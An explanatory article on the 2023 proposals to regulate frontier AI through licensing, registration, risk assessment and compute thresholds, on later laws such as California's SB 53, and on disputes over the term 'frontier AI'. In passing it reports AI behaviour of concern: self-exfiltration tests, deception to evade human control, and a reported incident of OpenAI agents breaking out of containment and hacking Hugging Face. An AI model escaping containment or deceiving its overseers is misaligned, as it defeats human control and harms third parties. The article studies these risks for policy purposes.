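# The 2023 proposals to regulate frontier AI by registration, safety standards, risk assessment and licensing

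## What was proposed in 2023, and by whom

Proposals to regulate frontier AI, most of them from 2023, would place special legal duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The duties would apply to the model itself, however customers later used it, and would begin before its public release or, in some versions, before its training. AI companies, academics, think tanks and two United States senators put forward such plans within about six months. The fullest was *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 others (2023), which defined "frontier AI" as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

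### Models, computing power and access

The models in question are foundation models, which a developer trains on broad data, such as billions of pages of public text, and other people then adapt to many different tasks. Engineers used to build separate, smaller models, each for a single job such as translation. Microsoft's policy blueprint *Governing AI* (2023) contrasted these with a single large model that can summarise a speech, search legal files and write computer code. Much of the case for regulating such a model, rather than its uses, starts from the fact that its developer cannot list in advance everything customers will do with it.

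Training adjusts a model's weights, the many numbers that determine how it responds, usually by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Several of the proposals used compute as a stand-in for capability because performance has tended to rise with it and developers can estimate it before training starts. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but far less to run. A developer or customer can also fine-tune a finished model by training it further on narrower data to improve it at a chosen task.

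Most people use these models through a company's servers. Their software sends a request through an API (application programming interface, a channel between programs) and receives the model's answer, while the weights stay on the company's machines. The company can monitor how customers use the model, add restrictions or switch it off. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and fine-tune the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

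Three legal instruments recur in the proposals, and people often confuse them. Registration requires a developer to tell the government that it or its model exists, and perhaps to keep sending information, but the developer doesn't need anyone's consent to go ahead. Certification is a statement, by the developer or an outside body, that the developer meets a published standard. Where certification is voluntary, a developer without it may still release its model. A developer may not act without a licence where one is required, much as a drug company may not sell a new medicine until it has been properly tested, and the government can refuse or revoke the licence.

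### From the pause letter to the Bletchley summit

The year's first prominent demand came in late March, in an open letter signed by more than 1,100 people from the technology industry, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Business 2 Community described the letter as a call for a six-month pause, which would have applied to models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Later proposals were milder because they allowed development to continue under conditions.

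On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make, and Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, recorded Altman's answer. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass specific tests for dangerous capabilities before release, such as the ability to copy itself out of its developer's control. He also wanted audits by independent experts. He thought a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models the rules cover, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a capability threshold and offered two examples off the cuff: a model that can manipulate people's beliefs, and one that could help create new biological agents.

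The other two witnesses disagreed about how to regulate AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked for a safety review like the one the US Food and Drug Administration gives to medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM argued that government should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She saw no need for a new agency, although under questioning she allowed that some tools might need a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that a rule about uses could work on a tool that will write a joke for one person and help another with election fraud. The disagreement over whether to regulate models or their uses continued in later debates. Altman's own emphasis had changed by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate and, Fortune (2025) reported, stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down.

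Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, published its blueprint on 25 May 2023 and endorsed Altman's call for licensing under a new regulator. Under its plan, a company seeking a licence would notify the government before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities, have internal and outside experts test it before release, and pass several checkpoints. Microsoft also wanted licences for the data centres that train and run the models. Their operators would have to meet security standards, and might report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run.

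Anderljung and colleagues released their white paper on 6 July. In the same month, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. The commitments had no legal force, but some resembled the proposed rules. Microsoft (2023), for instance, promised that independent experts would red-team any new, highly capable model that the company itself trained. Before release, they would deliberately attack the model to find its faults, including dangerous capabilities.

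In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a framework for an AI law whose first element was a licensing regime. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee that had heard Altman, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) dates the announcement to 8 September and adds that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, gives the date as 7 September and lists the framework as not enacted. Microsoft backed the framework on 12 September in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023).

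Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), a group of 24 researchers from several countries led by two of the best-known scientists in the field, then took up the same instruments in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They were more alarmed than the July authors. They warned that companies might build autonomous systems that nobody could control, and asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley dates their paper to 24 October. Six days later President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and at the start of November the British government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Two of the July authors, Anderljung and Korinek (2024), thought much remained to be done. In January, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, they called for strong oversight,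 transparent reporting requirements and risk management for the most advanced systems.

### The plan in the July white paper

Most AI rules, in force or proposed, dealt with the setting in which a system is used, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules valuable but argued that they would miss some of the most serious risks, for three reasons. First, a model may have dangerous capabilities that its developer did not expect. Second, a developer cannot reliably prevent a deployed model from causing harm (the deployment safety problem), because users find ways around the safeguards and nobody knows how to make a model's behaviour match its designers' intentions in every case. Third, capabilities proliferate beyond the original developer through open release, imitation or theft, and so reach criminals and hostile governments that no regulator can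 supervise.

The unexpected capabilities problem is that a developer may release a dangerous ability without knowing it is there, since nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task. As developers enlarge a model and its training, its average error falls fairly smoothly, but its skill at a particular task can improve suddenly. Researchers had seen this in several language models, on tasks as different as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Critics disputed whether the jumps were real. "Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledged the dispute, but its argument does not depend on the jumps, because people also keep finding new abilities in a model after release. Users discovered that telling a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems. Others connected models to calculators and search engines, or fine-tuned them. Faults can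 also come to light late. GPT-3 had been available for years when a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Microsoft had reported that some advances surprised the company and had not been observable in smaller models, and that it sometimes learned a model's outer limits only through controlled releases to users. Regulators therefore need testing to start before release and continue afterwards.

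"Frontier AI Regulation" proposes three building blocks of a regulatory regime to address the three problems it identifies. The first is a process for writing safety standards, involving AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives. The second is giving regulators visibility into what developers are doing through registration, reporting duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The third is compliance, with options ranging from voluntary self-certification, to a supervisory authority that can demand information and impose fines, to a licence requirement for releasing a frontier model and possibly for developing one.

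The paper also contains a first draft of what the standards might require:

- Developers assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, that is, how reliably it does what its user or developer intends.
- Outside experts examine the model, with enough access, time and money to do it properly.
- The assessed risk decides the release, on a scale that runs from no extra restrictions to no release at all.
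- Developers keep watching after release, for example by repeating a lighter assessment every three months, and tighten the safeguards if the risk turns out to be higher.

The paper presented these four practices as suitable for other foundation models too. It expected stricter ones to follow for frontier models, such as a limit on how far each new model may go beyond the last one known to be safe.

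The paper was definite that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and that governments would have to intervene, but it offered options for the form of intervention. It considered licensing warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests a risk of large-scale harm and other approaches appear inadequate. Licensing the AI systems of 2023, it said, could impose burdens out of proportion to the danger, since no model then in use appeared to have the dangerous capabilities at issue. In a shorter summary, *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager listed among their open questions whether a licensing regime was "both warranted and feasible right now". For the present, the paper proposed work on standards and more visibility for regulators.

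Individual authors may have wanted more or less than the paper proposed. According to a note on its first page, being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim. One of the six lead authors wrote in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch* that, in their personal view, some form of licensing would likely be necessary, provided that competition rules and legal liability accompanied it.

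The whole design also depends on highly capable models continuing to require large resources to develop, an assumption the paper states openly. In their summary, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected development to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so the rules would affect only a handful of rich companies. The paper concedes that if millions of people could build such a model, it might make more sense to regulate uses and defend against dangerous uses.

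### Five proposals compared

The table sets the white paper beside the four other main proposals. The senators' row follows the text published by Senator Blumenthal's office.

| Proposal | What triggers the rules | Registration | Licence | Risk assessment | New agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony (May) | A capability threshold, or a compute threshold as the easier substitute | Not proposed separately | Yes, for models well beyond those of 2023 | Yes: capability tests before release, and independent audits | Yes |
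| Microsoft (May) | High capability, measured by compute at first and by capabilities later | Notice of large training runs, as a licence condition | Yes, for training, for release and for data centres | Yes, with internal and outside testing | Yes |
| Anderljung and colleagues (July) | Foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities; compute as a first test | Yes, with reporting duties | An option, for the highest-risk activities only | Yes, with outside scrutiny | Left open |
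| Blumenthal and Hawley (September) | Sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Yes | Yes | Yes: risk management and testing before release | Yes, an independent oversight body |
| Bengio and colleagues (October) | The few most powerful systems, with duties that grow with capability | Yes, while a system is still in development | Governments should be ready to license exceptionally capable future systems | Yes: regulators test before release, and companies must show that risks are acceptable | Strong national institutions, none specified |

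All five proposals would have the most capable models tested for danger before release. That agreement counts for less than five independent opinions would, because some of the same people and organisations supported or helped write several of them. Microsoft endorsed Altman's plan and then the senators'. Employees of OpenAI and Microsoft co-wrote the July paper, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto co-wrote both that paper and the one by Bengio and colleagues.

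The proposals differed mainly on timing. Blumenthal and Hawley named GPT-4, a product already on the market, so their licence would have applied to existing models as soon as a law took effect. Altman had told the same subcommittee that he wanted licensing not for what models could do at the time, but for the approach to artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most mental work. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to immediately build the capacity to license, and to use it when systems appeared that could escape human control. Until regulation was complete, they wanted companies to publish commitments to specific safety measures they would take if particular dangerous capabilities appeared in their models.

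The senators were also the only ones to combine two kinds of trigger. Their rules would cover a powerful general-purpose model whatever its use, and a facial recognition system because of its use, which was part of what Montgomery had argued for. Their outline is less careful than the July paper about how licensing would work. They called for a licensing regime and then said that companies should register, with the licence conditional on risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting. They did not specify whether a company would need the licence before training a model or only before releasing it.

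## How "frontier AI" was defined and where the legal line was drawn

All five proposals needed a rule that developers could use to determine whether their next model was covered, but none supplied a finished one. Anderljung and colleagues came closest. They offered a working definition, acknowledged that it was too imprecise for a statute, and described in an appendix how lawmakers might do better. Legislators in the United States and Europe have since relied mainly on the simplest method in that appendix, which is to count the operations used in training. By December 2026 there was good evidence that this method misses some of the most capable models.

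### The parts of the 2023 definition

The white paper defines a frontier AI model as a foundation model that is "highly capable" and "could" have abilities dangerous enough to create "severe risks to public safety". Limiting the definition to foundation models excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones. The paper cites researchers who set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find and got more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be at least as toxic. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left such systems out because anyone who trains a model to maximise toxicity intends the harm or can foresee it, so targeted laws can deal with that person. Where those laws have gaps, the paper called for urgent amendment. The developer of a foundation model, by contrast, may not know that the danger is there. However,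 a foundation model that someone could fine-tune into a dangerous narrow system still counts as frontier AI.

The paper set no numerical threshold for "highly capable". It suggested that regulators start with models that advance the state of the art, and initially identify them by their very large amounts of training compute. "Severe risks to public safety" meant significant physical harm, or disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, through misuse or accident. The paper listed four capabilities that might qualify: enabling a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control by deception. It did not settle how advanced any of these capabilities would have to be. As a rough test, the appendix suggested that the harm should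 be so serious that remedies after the event would not suffice.

The definition covers models that "could" have dangerous capabilities because several of the proposed safety practices apply before anyone knows what a model can do. A definition restricted to models that do have such capabilities would take effect too late, and in July 2023 it would have covered no model then in use. But almost any large model "could" turn out to be dangerous if nobody can predict what it will learn. The appendix therefore requires good reason to believe that a model could be dangerous, and describes it as prudent for regulators to assume this of the next generation of state-of-the-art models.

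### Defining the frontier by novelty

Under this definition, someone has to assess how dangerous a model is likely to be before knowing whether the rules apply to it, even though such an assessment is the main thing the rules require. For this reason, some of the paper's authors preferred to define frontier AI development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities. A regulator could apply that definition by covering models trained with more compute than any system already in use, without having to judge their danger. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, has similarly defined frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones.

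Shevlane and colleagues had offered another definition in May 2023, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They defined a frontier model as one that is close to or above the average capability of the most capable existing models and differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The second condition excludes near copies of models that people have already studied. A model of ordinary size with a new architecture can still qualify if it is capable enough.

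Over time, a definition based on danger and one based on novelty come to cover different models. Suppose a model could help an amateur make a pathogen and was the best in the world when it was released. Three years later, dozens of better models are on sale, so it no longer counts as frontier under the novelty definition, but it is as dangerous as before unless society's defences have improved. A new record-holder that testers have shown to be harmless counts as frontier under the novelty definition but not under the danger one. The choice of definition matters a good deal when a legislature has to set a numerical threshold.

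### What a legal definition has to do

Anderljung and colleagues took general criteria for a good definition from legal scholarship. It should cover the cases that need regulating and no others, make it clear with little effort whether a case falls under it, be usable in principle by non-experts, and accommodate technical progress. They added that a developer should know before training starts whether the rules cover the planned model, because the rules might govern training as well as release.

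That requirement favours definitions based on what goes into a model (data, algorithms, compute) over definitions based on what it can do (capabilities, test scores). It is also hard to reconcile with the unexpected capabilities problem, since inputs cannot reliably identify dangers that nobody can predict. "Frontier AI Regulation" accepts this limitation, predicts that any workable definition will cover too much, and calls for clear exemptions for models with no reasonable probability of being dangerous.

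One option in "Frontier AI Regulation" was to have an expert regulator keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it as evidence came in. This is the most direct approach, but a list of capabilities does not tell a developer which training runs the rules cover. The paper also warned that regulators could lengthen the list over time until it burdened ordinary development. A legislature could limit this by prescribing factors for regulators to weigh, such as the scale and probability of harm that would not have happened without the model, perhaps on a scale like that of Britain's National Risk Register. The paper expected such estimates to be exceedingly difficult and contentious.

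A fixed compute threshold avoids these problems. The paper's example was 10^26 FLOP, which at the time would have cost roughly $100 million or more for the compute alone. Developers know the figure in advance, and anyone who can afford the run can probably afford to comply. The paper also suggested exempting everything below the threshold, so that small firms and university laboratories would know they were not covered. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, agrees that compute is easy to measure. However, it warns that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a rule based on compute can easily fail to serve its purpose.

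The appendix also discussed a threshold that falls over time. A formula would lower it according to how well new models performed on standard benchmarks, much as American statutes adjust sums of money for inflation. Alternatively, the law could drop the numerical threshold and cover only planned models likely to outperform the most capable model already shown to be safe. The regulated category would then shrink as evidence of safety accumulated. However, it is hard to predict whether a new model will outperform a known safe one. A better algorithm may allow it to do so with less compute and less data, and the regulator would need commercially sensitive details of the design to notice.

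### Three hard cases

Of these options, only a list of capabilities would cover the toxic-molecule system, and only if the list were not limited to foundation models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered some narrow models by setting a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A system trained on chemical compounds would probably still have fallen outside the order. The white paper's position that other laws should deal with such systems is reasonable as long as legislators write those laws.

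A developer could also train a model to just below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and release it openly. Suppose the developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and someone else downloads the weights and trains the model with another 2 × 10^25. The resulting model has used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, although neither party reached the threshold alone. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this and suggested minimal requirements for the open release of models within one or two orders of magnitude of the threshold, so from 10^25 or even 10^24 FLOP upwards. This would solve the problem, but it would extend some regulation to models trained with as little as a hundredth of the threshold compute.

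Then there is the efficient model that sits below the line and matches one above it. How serious this is depends on how fast training methods improve. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, then after *t* years it needs

10^26 ÷ 6^*t* FLOP.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, matching a model originally trained with 10^26 FLOP takes about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. At the 2023 price of compute, the two-year figure would cost about $3 million instead of $100 million, which many companies could afford. After two years of such progress, a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP is as capable as one that would originally have needed 3.6 × 10^27, and it is still exempt.

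The sixfold rate is an estimate, and progress may not be equally fast for every skill. But a fixed threshold would become outdated even at a much slower rate. At threefold a year, the requirement after two years would be 1.1 × 10^25, one-ninth of the threshold.

Meanwhile, the number of models above the line is growing because developers also use more compute. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* notes that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 when the Biden order adopted it. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold is therefore becoming too high for a law aimed at dangerous capabilities, which need less compute every year, and too low for a law aimed at the handful of most advanced models. Lowering it would help with the first aim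 but hinder the second, and raising it would do the reverse, so no adjustment can satisfy a legislature that wants both.

### The thresholds that legislators chose

The table compares the compute tests in the main measures since 2023. It includes SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed in 2024, because its drafters tried two quite different solutions to the problem of drift. Details of the first three measures come from *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, those of SB 53 from the California Department of Technology, and those of the RAISE Act from Maldonado.

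| Measure | Compute line | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biden executive order (October 2023), interim test | Above 10^26; above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Above 10^25, as a presumption of systemic risk | The European Commission can add a model of equivalent capability or impact |
| California SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | Above 10^26 | Training must also cost more than $100 million |
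| California SB 53 (2025) | Above 10^26, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Strictest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, after the amendments of March 2026 | Above 10^26 | California's language, in place of a $100 million cost floor and a clause on distilled models |

The Biden order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, contained two definitions. The broad one, which resembled the white paper's, covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (another name for weights) that performed well at dangerous tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. Three of the order's examples of these tasks resemble three of the paper's four: making weapons accessible to non-experts, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to the finished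 product. For the reporting duties, the order used only the compute threshold in the table until the Department of Commerce could write a better definition.

The version of California's SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model of 2024. The second test would have kept equally capable models covered even as the compute needed to train them fell. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the assembly replaced that test with a minimum training cost. A model then had to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds to be covered, so as compute became cheaper, a model could exceed 10^26 operations and still be exempt.

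The EU's arrangement is the most flexible. Its threshold is ten times lower, but crossing it only creates a presumption, which a developer can rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission may change the threshold as algorithms or hardware improve. This is similar to the white paper's falling threshold, except that officials, rather than a formula, would decide each change. Because the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, it is closer to the relative definition that some of the paper's authors preferred.

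SB 53 adds the computing power used for further training to the original total, so the stranger in the example above who takes the model to 1.1 × 10^26 has made a "frontier model". But the law places its duties on a "frontier developer", which it defines as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. On a plain reading, neither the original developer nor the stranger fits this definition, so nobody has those duties for the model.

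New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Distillation gives the smaller model much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The amendments removed this provision, and the amended act follows California in counting only computing operations.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Developers normally keep their training compute secret, and until late 2026 outsiders could only estimate how many leading models fell below 10^26 operations. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, and that some took considerably less. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, summarises his statement,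 which accompanied Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer on how to measure progress.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work done after the initial training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov observed that "most" does not rule out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26.

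That reservation matters legally because SB 53 makes a company a frontier developer once it trains a single model above the threshold. Anthropic may well remain covered even if most of its products do not count as frontier models. The law would not cover a company that reached the same level of capability without ever doing a very large training run.

The disclosure weakens the case for the compute proxy proposed in 2023 but does not refute it. Anderljung and colleagues had written that the scope should be sensitive to features other than compute, and that a fixed threshold would catch less over time. McCandlish still regards compute as an important basis of AI research. The blanket exemption for models under 10^26 operations has held up worst. It was justified on the grounds that such models had no reasonable probability of dangerous capabilities, but some of them are now among the most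 capable in the world. The disclosure also weakens the claim that compute is easy to verify. McCandlish says outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models needed, so they could not have told which of them the law covered.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, which would make California's number match the EU's. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the tenfold reduction would offset only about 15 months of progress.

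McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 line for the law's failure to cover an incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The evidence for this is less clear. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold might concern the incident's severity rather than the model's training compute, in which case a lower compute line would have made no difference.

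### Capability, spending and size as alternatives

A capability test directly measures what the law is meant to regulate. Maldonado recommends that Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and to update it regularly. Such a definition would cover distilled models and would also work for reasoning models, which use much of their compute in answering questions and relatively little in training. However, as the 2023 appendix noted, developers would find out whether the rules apply only after building the model. In comments to a California working group, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) favoured using compute as an initial filter, complemented by capability evaluations. This seems the best use of a compute threshold, provided that it is low enough, since a dangerous model below it would get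 no scrutiny, while a harmless model above it would only have to undergo some tests.

Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training, is a possible compromise. It reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, and developers can forecast it. Kaplan discusses it as a basis for limits that AI companies might adopt to slow progress until they can better understand and monitor their systems. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. The white paper had already cautioned that loss is an unreliable guide to performance on particular tasks, which would include helping with a biological weapon.

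Spending can be measured for one training run or for a whole company, and the two figures differ greatly. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 2023 prices would cost about 1% of that quarter's total. A cost threshold for each run, like the one in SB 1047, therefore covers only a small part of what a leading developer does. Total spending would also include the experiments that produce better algorithms, and it is much harder to reduce through engineering. But it would also capture some companies that spend heavily on serving customers and train nothing dangerous, so it too is better suited to choosing which companies to examine than to establishing that they pose a risk.

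Developer size is the easiest of these to check, since a company knows its revenue before it trains anything and accountants can confirm it. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to the bill that became SB 53, to spare smaller start-ups. The threshold was $500 million by September, according to the committee's later analysis (2025). Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell has no revenue, and the California Legislature conceded in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. SB 53 applies the revenue test in addition to the compute test, so the revenue test can only narrow the law. If it had been an alternative to the compute test, covering every general-purpose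 model from a sufficiently large developer, it would have caught the Claude models that fall below the 10^26 compute threshold.

California has begun to reconsider where it draws the legal line. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions in SB 53. Under the law, it must prefer simple definitions that people can apply before training and outsiders can verify, which favours compute or revenue over capability. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California's office, 2026) describes a review that recommends baseline safety standards for all AI companies, whatever the size of their models.

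## Objections to the term "frontier AI"

California and New York both call the models they regulate "frontier" models, and critics have disputed that word since July 2023. Part of the dispute is about its origin, because a term invented by an AI company would be an awkward choice for a law meant to restrain AI companies.

### From "new research" to "dangerous model"

Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, traced the phrase in *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on the blog Making Science Public from shortly before the Bletchley summit. "Frontier" had long been an adjective for anything at the forefront of research. The Oxford English Dictionary illustrates it with a 1955 sentence about guided missiles and a 2018 sentence that lists AI among several promising "frontier technologies". Nerlich searched a news database and found the exact phrase "frontier AI" from about 2018, often in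 Chinese sources. In March 2018, China Daily reported the science minister's plans for research on "frontier AI-related science issues", and a month later CIO Magazine described China as leading in "frontier AI research such as deep learning".

Nerlich found only nine academic articles containing "frontier AI" in the database Scopus. The earliest was a 2019 paper on medicine by Chinese authors. Another Chinese paper from 2019, on finance, counted expert systems among "frontier artificial intelligence technologies", although these were decades old. None of these writers used the phrase to mean a dangerous class of model. Nerlich skimmed her results and called for more research, so the phrase may well be older than 2018.

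The meaning of "frontier AI" changed in two steps in 2023. In May, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) defined the frontier by capability and novelty, and argued that extreme risks would be concentrated there in the near term. In July, Anderljung and colleagues made danger part of the definition.

Some of the companies and governments that adopted the term left danger out of its definition. The founders of the Frontier Model Forum defined frontier models only by capability, as large models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. The British government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce in April and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. It explained the new name in almost the same words as the July summary by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, including the threat to "public safety and global security". But on 26 September, in its introduction to the Bletchley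 summit, it defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The definition by capability has since spread further. Governments and companies used it at the Seoul summit in 2024, and Schuett, who co-wrote the July paper, adopted it in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*.

### Did OpenAI coin it?

On 16 October 2023 the British government publicised the summit's agenda on Twitter. Jack Stilgoe, who teaches social studies of science at University College London, replied that ministers had let the AI industry set the agenda and that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* also credited OpenAI with the term, and named the July white paper as the source. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, asked Stilgoe for his evidence. He could find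 no proper definition before the one in the July paper, most of whose authors did not work for OpenAI, and he understood that people had used the term earlier. This exchange prompted Nerlich to search for the term's origin, and her results support Ó hÉigeartaigh.

The claim is wrong about who first used the phrase and exaggerates OpenAI's part in redefining it. Shevlane and colleagues, a group led from Google DeepMind, had already written about "frontier AI developers" in May. The July paper has 24 authors, of whom four gave OpenAI as an affiliation and a fifth had worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. Seven people co-wrote both papers, and only one of them was at OpenAI. But two of the July paper's six lead authors were OpenAI staff, and the company published the paper on its own website. It is fairer to say that a small circle of governance researchers, some of them employed by AI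 companies, gave an ordinary phrase a special meaning, and the companies then promoted the phrase. Stilgoe's larger complaint, that industry had too much influence over the summit, doesn't depend on who used the words first.

### Conquest and pioneers

Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called for people to reject the term altogether. Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier made a historical case against the frontier metaphor in February 2024, in Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

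1. White Americans expanded westward by taking land from the people who lived there.
2. The idea of a frontier made this respectable. It worked as a "permission structure", an excuse for the powerful to take what they wanted. Gold miners in 1840s California, for instance, trespassed on public land and still got to stake private claims there.
3. AI companies behave in a similar way. They train models on copyrighted work without a tested legal justification, and OpenAI paid dozens of Kenyans little more than a dollar an hour to process training data, some of it horrifying.
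4. To call this business a frontier therefore presents the companies as pioneers and makes their rule-breaking look like progress.

The last step of this argument is weak, because Sanders and Schneier give evidence about the history and the companies' conduct, but none that the word led anyone to excuse that conduct. A company short of training data has the same motive to use copyrighted books whatever people call its models. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas reviews some research on how terms influence AI policy. One study he cites found that policymakers, more than researchers, favour definitions of AI that stress human-like performance, and suggested that this might prime them to think about future threats. This evidence is suggestive at best, and it concerns a different term. American legislators have used "frontier" to identify the models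 to which extra duties apply, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the word is a slogan for uncontrolled AI.

The word "frontier" also has different associations for different audiences. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions one person who connected it with American colonialism. The post also notes that the word is well received in Washington, where John F. Kennedy had a "New Frontier" program and legislators later proposed an Endless Frontier Act.

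In *Frontier Panic*, the geographer Stephanie Wakefield (2026) values the American frontier as a place of freedom and experiment. She complains that AI laboratories and safety advocates have turned the word into the name of a danger zone that only experts may manage. She thinks this new meaning justifies too much control, whereas Sanders and Schneier object that the old meaning justifies too little. None of them has measured how the word affects people.

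### Hypothetical models and systems in use

Another objection is that the term draws officials' attention away from the harm AI already does. "Frontier AI Regulation", published in July, concedes that no model then in use appeared dangerous enough to qualify. Ministers and officials can deal with only so many problems at once, critics argue, so a government that organises its AI policy around the frontier will neglect people whom AI is already hurting. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at Sheffield, pointed to inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, justice and job interviews.

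The Bletchley summit is a good example of what the critics objected to. The UK government based the summit's scope on the most dangerous capabilities and concentrated on misuse and loss of control. Stilgoe suggested other priorities, including electoral misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy. The government answered that such matters were best handled through existing international and domestic processes, and cited its own white paper on AI regulation. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle, told Infosecurity Magazine that the white paper made no regulatory changes. Her reply undermines the government's answer, which depends on those other processes dealing with the issues the summit left out.

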